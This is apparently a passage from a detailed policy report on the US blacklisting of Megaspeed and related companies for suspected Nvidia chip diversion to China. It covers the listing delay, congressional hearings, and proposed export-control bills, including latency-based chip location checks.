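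The statement also gives no result from the on-site check, although it calls the check an "enforcement action", a term lawyers more often use for a penalty. It credits the investigation to the "excellent work" of Commerce under Howard Lutnick, but the department had opened the case before he became secretary in February 2025. These small details make the statement read partly as a defence of Lutnick, who was by then under pressure over another delay.

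### The delay in the listing

The Financial Times reported a delay in adding Megaspeed to the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department had reportedly pushed for the listing, said on 13 November that "Commerce has the pen". Three days later Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." It is unclear from this remark whether Trump knew of a delay or was guessing. Public Trust Tracker records both men's statements.

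The procedure makes a long delay by one department harder to explain than Bessent's remark suggests. Commerce chairs the committee that decides on listings, but any department on it can propose one. The members must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless they all agree to wait, and a majority is enough to add a company. A department that loses the vote can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the president. So if other departments had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, they could have forced a decision. The committee doesn't publish its votes, but perhaps nobody formally proposed the listing, or perhaps everyone agreed to postpone the vote. Commerce also drafts and publishes the rule, so it could have held up a listing that the committee had already approved.

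One possible reason for officials to wait was the criminal case, since a public listing can lead suspects to destroy records or move equipment. That reason was weaker than usual because Megaspeed had known of the US government's interest since the on-site check.

Trade diplomacy may have mattered more. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 checked the titles of the 14 rules that BIS had published earlier in 2026 and found only two about the Entity List (*米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに*, 2026). One removed a Turkish company and the other removed two addresses of a company in Hong Kong, so Megaspeed and the six others were the year's first additions. That looks like a general reluctance to blacklist companies during the trade truce that Washington and Beijing reached in late 2025. If so, Megaspeed did not need a protector at Nvidia to stay off the list.

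The truce cannot explain why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not blacklist Megaspeed in the summer of 2025, however. Its *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added other companies that September, three months after the on-site check, and could have included Megaspeed. Either the evidence was not ready, or prosecutors asked BIS to wait, or someone decided against it for reasons that are not public.

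Megaspeed imported $787 million of hardware after Nvidia's ban. Other figures in the case imply prices of about $31,000 to $44,000 a chip, so this would be between 18,000 and 25,000 chips. If BIS had listed the company in June 2025, suppliers would have needed a licence for these deliveries, apart from goods already on their way, and could have expected BIS to refuse it.

BIS could also have acted more quietly by sending "is informed" letters about Megaspeed to Nvidia and the server assemblers. It does not publish such letters, so it may have sent some after June 2025, but the continuing imports suggest that it did not send them to every relevant company. BIS can also issue a temporary order that bars a company from receiving American goods for up to 180 days when it believes a violation is imminent, but nobody has reported such an order against Megaspeed.

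### The rule of 23 November 2026

BIS filed the listing as document 2026-23999 at 4.15 p.m. in Washington on 23 November. It took effect immediately, two days before its publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. 日本時事新聞 reported that BIS had not issued a press release about it by the evening of 24 November, Washington time, which is unusual for the best-known company in a national scandal.

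The rule names seven companies.

| Company | Listed under | Locations given | Reported role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Beach Road and Collyer Quay | The company that Alice Huang ran |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Sin Ming Lane and Venture Drive | Megaspeed's parent |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) | Singapore | Bras Basah Road | Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed customer |
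| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Eko Galleria in Johor, another address in Johor Bahru, and Klang | Megaspeed subsidiary that imported chips |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | The same three as Speedmatrix | No public explanation |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Four, including Eko Galleria | No public explanation |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Pathum Wan, Bangkok | No public explanation |

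The rule lists Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International at the same address, unit B0342 in Eko Galleria, a commercial complex in Johor, and MSFusion at the unit next door. It also lists 7Road International, Megaspeed's old name, as an alias of both the Singapore and the Thai company. It does not state who owns which company or what any of them did.

The rule lists three addresses for PT Megaspeed International, all in Malaysia, and has no Indonesian section, even though "PT" is the usual abbreviation for a limited company in Indonesia. Some of Megaspeed's chips went to Indonesia. If this company received them, an exporter in Jakarta should still find it by name but could miss it when searching by country or address.

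BIS listed all seven companies because it sees a "significant risk" that they are helping, or will help, to divert advanced computing goods to unauthorised uses or users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS does not claim in the rule that a diversion has been proved. The rule also doesn't describe any suspect shipment or name a recipient in China.

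BIS has used stronger language about another company. In the Federal Register's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024), it said that the company "has diverted or attempted to divert" American goods to Russia. It said the shipments had probably gone to a party in Russia's aerospace sector, and that the company had been evasive in ways that prevented end-use checks or made them inaccurate. Megaspeed's entry contains neither accusation. The lack of an evasion charge is at least consistent with Megaspeed's claim that it cooperated with inspections.

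The milder wording supports few further conclusions. BIS may have lacked evidence of a completed diversion, or it may equally have had some and kept it out of a public document because prosecutors wanted to use it. Five departments can also agree more easily on a risk than on a fact. Megaspeed and the other six face the same restrictions as the company accused of sending goods to Russia. They all need a licence for everything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial.

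The listed companies can ask the committee to remove them, but they have few other ways to challenge a listing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS list a company without inviting public comment and exempts such decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge an agency in court. Alibaba could still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but courts tend to defer to the government on national security.

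### What the listing changes in practice

Nvidia had officially stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS listed it. Four days before the listing, the remote-access rule, which Morrison Foerster describes, also began requiring a licence for advanced chips bound for such a company. So for Nvidia's best chips, the listing mainly replaced a case-by-case licence review with a likely refusal.

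Blacklisting adds more for other goods and other sellers. Nvidia's "no sell" list was a private decision, and the imports that followed suggest that it did not reliably bind the assemblers, distributors and second-hand dealers further down the chain. All of them now need a licence to supply Megaspeed, and will still need one if Nvidia changes its mind. The requirement also covers network cards, ordinary processors, power supplies and commercial software, as long as they are subject to the EAR. A dealer who sells to Megaspeed can no longer plausibly claim to have seen nothing wrong with the customer.

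Goods that were already travelling on 23 November have until 23 December to arrive under the old terms. This mostly helps suppliers of less sensitive equipment. It should not have let in many more AI chips, because the remote-access rule already covered those.

The listing does not recover the chips Megaspeed already has. BIS cannot seize servers in Malaysia, and the company may go on running them. The Entity List restricts what a company can receive, so it does not directly stop Megaspeed from selling its servers, but other rules limit such sales. Anyone who bought the chips knowing they had reached Megaspeed unlawfully would break the law. Even if the chips had arrived lawfully, the remote-access rule would require a licence to transfer them to another non-American company in Malaysia.

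The listing makes servicing difficult. An engineer can advise Megaspeed about a fault by phone if the advice includes no controlled technical information, but needs a licence to bring a replacement board. Software that anyone can download freely is mostly outside the EAR. If 5 per cent of the working chips in a hall of 10,000 failed each year and Megaspeed couldn't replace them, about 8,570 would still work after three years. A data centre would therefore lose capacity slowly, and Megaspeed could keep more chips running by taking parts from broken machines.

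The blacklisting could hurt Megaspeed's rental business sooner. To keep providing Chinese companies with large amounts of computing after 17 February 2027, Megaspeed would need a licence under the remote-access rule, and BIS is unlikely to grant one to a company it has just blacklisted. If Megaspeed depends on Chinese customers as heavily as its records suggest, being refused that licence could hurt it more than losing access to new chips.

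Alibaba is in a better position because the listing covers Apex but not its parent or Alibaba's other subsidiaries. Apex can no longer buy American hardware without a licence, but as a Chinese-owned company it already needed one for advanced chips. Another Alibaba subsidiary could rent the same amount of computing from a different operator, under the same remote-access rule that would apply to Apex.

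### Companies that the list does not name

The seven don't include Megaspeed's American and Australian affiliates, or the Chinese companies connected to Alice Huang's family whose loan filings describe restricted Nvidia servers. BIS may have thought it unnecessary to list the Chinese companies, because exporters already need a licence to send such chips to China. But a listing would have covered everything else those companies buy, and warned banks and suppliers.

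A bigger weakness is that a blacklisted business can set up a new company. Registering one in Singapore costs a few hundred dollars and can take less than a day. The new company would not be on the list, so a distributor that checked only its name would find no match.

An exporter that knows Megaspeed will end up with the goods needs a licence, even if another company's name is on the invoice. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) continues to pursue shell structures and front companies. A buyer at unit B0343 of Eko Galleria should make any careful seller suspicious, but the seller has to notice, and BIS has to prove afterwards what the seller noticed. The remote-access rule creates another obstacle for a new shell company by requiring a licence for its AI chips too. In that rule, BIS also warns that foreign companies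 that help with evasion may face listings and temporary export bans themselves.

### The 50 per cent ownership rule

In September 2025 BIS tried to extend the blacklist to companies that listed firms owned. Until then, a listed firm's licence requirement did not automatically apply to its subsidiaries. An unlisted subsidiary could lawfully buy what its parent could not, provided that it was legally separate and kept the goods.

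The new rule, often called the 50 per cent rule or the Affiliates Rule, extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties (Federal Register, 2025). BIS modelled it on the Treasury's long-standing approach to financial sanctions, so banks and large exporters already knew how to check for such ownership.

The shares of several listed owners count together. If Swiftdata held 30 per cent of a new data centre company and Apex held 20 per cent, the new company would be covered. If they held 30 and 19 per cent, it would not be covered, but an exporter would have to treat the large stakes as a red flag. The rule extends to companies that a listed company owns, but not to the listed company's own parents. Exports to a company that Megaspeed owns would need a licence, while exports to Alibaba would not need one merely because it is Apex's parent.

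An exporter that knew a buyer had a listed owner, but not how large the stake was, had to find out or apply for a licence. Companies complained about this requirement with some justification, because many countries do not publish who owns a company, so an exporter could break the rule without meaning to. The law firm Fenwick describes the difficulty for businesses without ready access to ownership information. But BIS cannot list subsidiaries as fast as a determined company can create them, and the exporter is usually better placed than BIS to ask a buyer who owns it.

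The rule was in force for only about six weeks. BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), after the truce in which China agreed to hold back new export controls on rare earths. During the suspension, the restrictions apply only to the companies and addresses on the list (Fenwick).

After suspending the ownership rule for a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason in its notice, but it may have chosen a short extension so that it could still use the rule as leverage in talks with China. The extension took effect two weeks before BIS listed Megaspeed, so the rule has never applied to the company's subsidiaries.

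If BIS lets the suspension lapse in January, any foreign company at least half owned by Megaspeed or Swiftdata will need a licence, without BIS having to find and name it first. That might include the Australian affiliate, depending on who owns it. The rule covers only foreign companies, so it would not apply to the American affiliate and would not have applied to Aivres, the Californian assembler with a blacklisted Chinese parent. It also would not cover a new company owned personally by one of Megaspeed's directors, since BIS has not listed any of the directors.

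## What Congress demanded and proposed

The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed about two years after opening its inquiry into the company, and by mid-November 2026 members of Congress from both parties wanted to know why it had taken so long. Congress cannot prosecute anyone, but within six weeks of The New York Times's first report, members had demanded records, questioned witnesses under oath, threatened to cut the department's budget and nearly agreed on a change to the law.

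### Letters and requests for records

Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons wrote to the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House on 11 November. They asked officials to preserve their records on Nvidia's exports, to confirm by 17 November that they had ordered this, and to brief members of Congress. They did not ask for the records themselves. The minority party cannot normally issue subpoenas, but Democrats take control of both chambers in January, as Mollman notes in *Howard Lutnick’s Nvidia testimony* (2026). They will then be much better placed to get any records that survive.

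The letter, which the Senate Banking Committee published, covers a memorandum on the suspected spying operation. Senior officials reportedly received the memorandum before Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026. If it discussed Megaspeed, officials had a reason to examine the company's purchases closely six months before they blacklisted it. The senators also wanted records of any discussion about giving Nvidia a defensive briefing, in which officials warn a company that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting its people. Jensen Huang says the government did not tell him of the suspicion.

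Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, also Democrats, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 19 November about Nvidia's contacts with the investigators. They asked whether Nvidia had received non-public information about evidence, targets or possible penalties, and whether Lutnick himself had talked to Nvidia about Megaspeed. They wanted answers by 1 December. EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026) reports that Kamlager-Dove's office separately asked for records from Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick used to run. Her office said the firm held about $310 million of Nvidia shares at the end of March 2026. The holding is weak evidence of a motive, because large financial firms usually hold Nvidia shares, and Cantor Fitzgerald may hold some of its shares for clients.

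Republicans sent letters too. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told Lutnick on 1 December to preserve records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro. According to Gioino, he also asked for a list of every "is informed" letter that BIS had issued since 1 January 2025. The list would show whether BIS privately warned any of Megaspeed's suppliers while keeping the company off the public blacklist. It would not cover the second half of 2024, when Megaspeed's large imports began.

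### What Jensen Huang told the House and the Senate

Members of two House committees questioned Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on 1 December. In his prepared statement he said he believed that Nvidia had complied with all export rules and that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, "to the best of my knowledge". Meeks said that by the end of the day Jensen Huang had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there.

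The Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority published its own summary, which Gioino relays. It says Jensen Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. Both accounts come from politicians who wanted to make a point. The chief executive of a company Nvidia's size might not normally know the figures for one customer, but Megaspeed had been in the news for a month, and Huang had told Bloomberg in October that Nvidia had counted every chip it had deployed.

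Two days later, Huang repeated the admission in public before the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Scott, as Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were smuggled to China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion.

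Nvidia chief Jensen Huang maintained that the company had complied with the export controls, and he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia could have complied even if its chips were smuggled, because a later buyer can smuggle servers that were first sold lawfully. Jensen Huang's acknowledgment of smuggling does not settle what Nvidia's staff knew.

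It also doesn't settle whether Megaspeed was involved. Jensen Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating whether the company or its affiliates had done so, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). That is a retreat from Nvidia's earlier statement that the claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked". AP adds that "the company" had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments, which is ambiguous but presumably refers to Megaspeed. If so, Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips was less complete than Huang suggested in October. Megaspeed's claim that it cooperated could still be true, because that claim was about inspections by the US government.

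Some senators focused more on Jensen Huang's judgement than on the supply chain. Katie Britt, a Republican, attributed his mistakes to arrogance, and Pete Ricketts wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors. Warren tried to steer the hearing back to exports. "The main questions here are not about who Mr. Huang slept with," she said (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

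Huang also disclosed that he had received two calls from Trump while out of his job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to let administration officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. By then, the Justice Department was running a criminal investigation in which Nvidia is a witness. The offer helps explain why some members of Congress do not want to leave the whole matter to the administration, though it does not show that anyone interfered with the investigation.

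### Lutnick's testimony

Scott first asked Lutnick to testify on 10 December, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*. His testimony is now due on 17 December. The Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily, so he is not yet legally required to attend.

Much of the pressure on the commerce secretary comes from his own party. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said on 6 December that something had gone "badly wrong" inside the Commerce Department. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says his department, State and Defense urged Commerce for months to blacklist Megaspeed. The next day a White House official told Mollman that Trump "maintains complete confidence in the secretary".

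Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told Newsweek that it would be unusual for Commerce to disregard advice from other agencies on such a matter. He thinks the department should have listed Megaspeed as soon as it opened the investigation. That seems too early, since officials need specific facts for a listing and gather them by investigating. Criticizing Commerce for not listing the company is much fairer by the summer of 2025, after the on-site check.

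Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, may be a more useful witness than Lutnick on the disputed handling of the inquiry. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked Kessler to appear, and Wilcox suggests a subpoena. A Commerce official said that Kessler did not explicitly authorise Nvidia to contact his investigators beforehand. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that he got in touch to find out what was happening after Singapore questioned Alice Huang, and that he did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged a listing.

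### The bills and the defence package

Three export-control bills are close to becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets US defence policy. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so members like to attach measures that might not pass alone. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott approved the three additions on 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Jensen Huang. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so Scott was the last person whose agreement the bills needed. He had not signalled support before, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026).

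The leaders had not released the final text by 4 December. Both chambers still have to vote on it, and the president has to sign it.

| Proposal | Sponsor or backer | Main provision | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Senator Tom Cotton, Representative Bill Huizenga | A way to verify that exported AI chips have not been diverted | Agreed for the NDAA |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Senator Jim Banks | No Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; 30 days for Congress to block other licences | Agreed for the NDAA |
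| Limits on remote access | Senator Dave McCormick, Representative Michael Lawler | Controls on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad | McCormick's language is in AI OVERWATCH; Lawler's separate bill has passed the House |
| MATCH Act | Backers include Elizabeth Warren | Tighter limits on chipmaking equipment for China | Agreed for the NDAA |
| Taking export controls away from Lutnick | Raised by members of Congress | None published | A threat |
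| Withholding Commerce's funding | Senator Chris Van Hollen | None published | A threat that he could act on from January |

The scandal did not produce the three bills, but it probably improved their chances. Banks got AI OVERWATCH into the Senate's version of the NDAA in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), more than three months before anyone reported on the two Huangs. In Reuters's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), lawmakers and advocates said Congress had become more likely to pass the bills.

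In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous defence bill. In September 2026 Nvidia and its rival AMD asked the administration to strip out or soften the new provisions, according to Mills's *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026). At the hearing Banks reminded Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight Banks's earlier bill, and asked how Huang could now be in favour.

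Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat on the House China committee, urged the Senate to act before then, according to EconoTimes' *US lawmaker seeks tighter chip export controls over Nvidia concerns* (2026). But Warren backs all three bills and her party is about to take over, so supporters would probably reintroduce them if they failed in December.

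### How a chip can show where it is

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check whether an exported chip is still where it should be. The most technically promising method measures how long the chip takes to respond to a message.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond (ms). The message has to reach the chip and the answer has to come back, so the chip can be no farther away than half the distance light covers in the total time:

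maximum distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

A reply within 2 ms therefore puts the chip within 300 km of the server that asked. The check works like this:

1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it, and sends the signature back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and confirms that the signature belongs to that particular chip.

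Because the number is new each time, nobody can replay an old answer. An accomplice in Malaysia could forward the message to a chip in Shanghai, but the extra distance would delay the reply.

Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least about 25 ms to reply to a landmark in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km away. A reply within 10 ms puts the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore, which rules out both places. A data centre in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, should pass this test easily.

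Checking a chip's location by reply time would be harder near the Chinese border, which matters because some known smuggling routes run through Vietnam. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the border, so a 2 ms reply to a landmark there could come from a chip in southern China. A faster reply or a second landmark would narrow the area.

### What the timing cannot show

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one can have causes other than distance. Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables do not run in straight lines, and every router and firewall adds a delay. A chip in Johor might take 30 ms to reply because its owner's network is badly set up, and an inspector who saw only that delay could not tell whether the chip was in Johor or Shanghai.

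A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't respond, whether it is in a smuggler's lorry, a warehouse, a repair shop or a bank's sealed network. If someone extracted the secret key, a cheap computer in Malaysia could send the correct responses while the chip ran in China, so the key has to be stored in a part of the chip that is very hard to open.

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, still finds this kind of check more robust than inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to send in their chips. They think the government could deploy it at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that it would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. But they warn that its significant shortcomings have received too little attention, and they want physical inspections to follow up the leads.

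Their design depends on someone keeping a central record of where each chip is meant to be, even after several resales. Without that record, a landmark could show that a chip was in Malaysia but not whether it belonged there. They recommend that an independent body certified by BIS run the landmarks, since a chipmaker would otherwise be checking on its own customers. They would also let companies try different methods before BIS settles on one.

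The number of false alarms would matter a great deal because BIS has only a dozen or so officers abroad. If 1 per cent of Megaspeed's 136,000 known chips missed a check on a given day for innocent reasons, that one company would account for 1,360 missing chips, or 170 eight-chip servers if whole servers dropped out together. The officers could visit the few cases where chips missed checks for weeks, but not every server that missed one.

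### Would location checks have caught Megaspeed?

Working location checks might have exposed much earlier the gap between the number of Blackwell chips that Megaspeed imported and the few thousand that Nvidia's visitors saw. Officials would have had a list, by serial number, of which chips were responding from South-East Asia and which were not. Chips that did not respond could still have been in boxes, waiting for a building to be ready. But officials could have asked the company to show them particular chips instead of relying on a tour.

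The Shanghai rack, which Gigabyte says it sent to Malaysia in late 2025, is an even better test. Its replies would have been suspiciously slow if someone had brought it online in Shanghai, and it would not have replied at all if they had kept it offline. Either way, BIS could have had a reason to call the Malaysian customer months before a journalist found the filing.

The checks would have missed any violation that depended on Megaspeed's ownership or headquarters, because chips in Johor would have passed. Response times also do not show who is renting a chip.

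The dates are less favourable, because senators and representatives introduced the bill in May 2025, when Megaspeed had already received much of its hardware. The original text gave Commerce six months to impose the requirement, so even if Congress had passed it at once, the requirement would have started in November 2025, around the time Gigabyte shipped the rack. The current version allows a year. If it becomes law in December 2026, chips may not need the new mechanism until the end of 2027.

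It also would not help the government locate chips that have already gone missing. The requirement applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so an honest owner selling an old server abroad might have to add the mechanism first, but a smuggler would ignore the rule.

### What the Chip Security Act actually requires

Commerce could satisfy the bill without using response times. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), defines a "chip security mechanism" to include periodic audits at the buyer's site as well as software, firmware and hardware. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists company attestations as another option.

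The choice between these would have been decisive for Megaspeed. The company was already willing to state that it followed the rules, so an attestation would only have put that claim in a signed document, and nobody could check it. BIS and Nvidia had both already visited. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that the word "periodic" does not require surprise visits.

Under the bill, the mechanism must allow "reliable verification", but only "to the maximum extent practicable, using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. So if the industry can persuade Commerce that response-time checks were not feasible in December 2026, Commerce can accept a weaker mechanism a year later.

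The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite in technical discussions, where their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine, so the claim rests on Foster's recollection.

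Nvidia's products support him, though. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets a customer monitor its chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, which can track processors for US government audits. The announcement came in the week of Jensen Huang's testimony, according to Dille's *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026).

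Requiring customers to install tracking software makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. The industry could fairly reply that monitoring willing customers is much easier than catching unwilling ones, because such software usually depends on the customer's cooperation and a customer who is diverting chips can switch it off. Even so, the new policy covers customers like Megaspeed. If Nvidia had required the software in June 2024, a refusal to install it would have been a warning sign before the first billion dollars of sales.

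Nvidia has also objected on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued against building kill switches or hidden access into chips, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. A kill switch would be dangerous in a chip that runs a hospital's systems. A location check only requires the chip to sign a number and doesn't let anyone turn it off. But it still adds code that could contain mistakes, and customers abroad may not care that it differs from a kill switch. In July, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features in the H20.

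The burden on most lawful buyers should be modest, since their chips are already online. It would be greater for those who have good reasons to keep their machines offline, and they would need inspections instead.

### Putting remote-access controls into law

Two proposals in Congress would restrict remote access. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that the bill was worrying Chinese AI companies even before BIS issued its own rule in November. McCormick's language would add a similar restriction through AI OVERWATCH.

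The BIS rule already covers much of what a law would, so a law would mainly add permanence. BIS can withdraw or suspend a rule without asking Congress, as it did with the 50 per cent ownership rule. A law could also remove some of the legal doubt left by BIS's 2009 opinion on rented computing.

A remote-access law would have covered Megaspeed's largest known business, its deals with Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. If it had been in force when the two companies made their main agreements in 2024 and 2025, they would have had to seek permission. BIS would then have learned who the customer was and how many racks it wanted, which would have been valuable even if BIS had approved the deal.

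The remote-access proposal would mostly have stopped conduct that was lawful at the time, and it would not have caught a server on its way to Shanghai. It could have helped indirectly by taking away a smuggler's cover story for a very large order. Data centres in South-East Asia would lose business and face more paperwork. McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) shows how closely smuggling and remote access have become linked, since Megaspeed is itself suspected of selling such access.

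### Banning Blackwell sales and reviewing licences

The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. If Congress enacts it in December 2026, the ban will last until at least mid-2028.

It would have made almost no difference to the Blackwell rack in Shanghai, because whoever moved the rack there was apparently ignoring the existing rule and would probably have ignored a firmer one.

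The ban limits the president's power to allow chip sales. Trump allowed H200 sales after a meeting with Xi Jinping, and without a law he could do the same with Blackwell. Supporters can reasonably want to prevent that, but presidential approval of sales is a different problem from smuggling.

The second part of the bill would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If it had been in force in 2026, members could have tried to stop the H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. They might have failed, since Congress would have to pass a resolution that the president could veto if the final text follows the law on arms sales. The review would at least inform Congress of the licences, which would help anyone trying to work out whether an H200 in Shanghai had arrived lawfully.

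Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) that such measures should be left out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American chip industry. The Blackwell ban costs Nvidia little for now, because the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China. The licence review could cost more, because a 30-day wait with a possible vote at the end would make Hopper sales harder to plan if Nvidia wanted to resume them.

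### Chipmaking equipment and the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment, and nothing in it would have caught any reported failure in the Megaspeed case. It would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators have softened the bill to allow this with American permission.

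The MATCH Act's connection to the case is economic. If China cannot rent or smuggle Nvidia's chips, it will want to make more of its own, which requires foreign machines. Anyone who thinks the chip controls are worth enforcing therefore has some reason to support the act as well.

It would also impose costs on companies that had nothing to do with Megaspeed, such as ASML, which expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. Beijing denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Dutch and Japanese governments would have to decide whether to follow Washington or resist it.

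### Taking export controls away from the Commerce Secretary

Some members of Congress have suggested stripping Lutnick of his authority over export controls, or removing him from office, because of the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed.

Whether moving BIS to another department would have shortened that delay depends on what held up the listing. Bessent says Treasury, State and Defense all wanted it, and those three could have forced a vote and outvoted Commerce. If they never forced a vote, moving BIS would not have helped, because the problem was that nobody used the procedure. If they did outvote Commerce and it then failed to publish the result, moving BIS would have helped, but so would a law giving Commerce a week to publish.

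Lutnick could clear this up on 17 December by saying whether the committee voted on Megaspeed before November 2026, and when.

A transfer would be slow and disruptive for lawful exporters. The export control law gives these powers specifically to the Commerce Secretary, so Congress would have to amend it, either with Trump's signature or over his veto. BIS would then have to move its licensing officers, computer systems and pending cases while companies waited for decisions.

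Van Hollen's threat is easier to carry out. He is in line to chair the Senate subcommittee that oversees Commerce's funding, and he has said he is prepared to withhold money from the department. This could be an effective way to get documents, but it wouldn't help enforcement if any of the cut fell on BIS, which needs more people to visit data centres.
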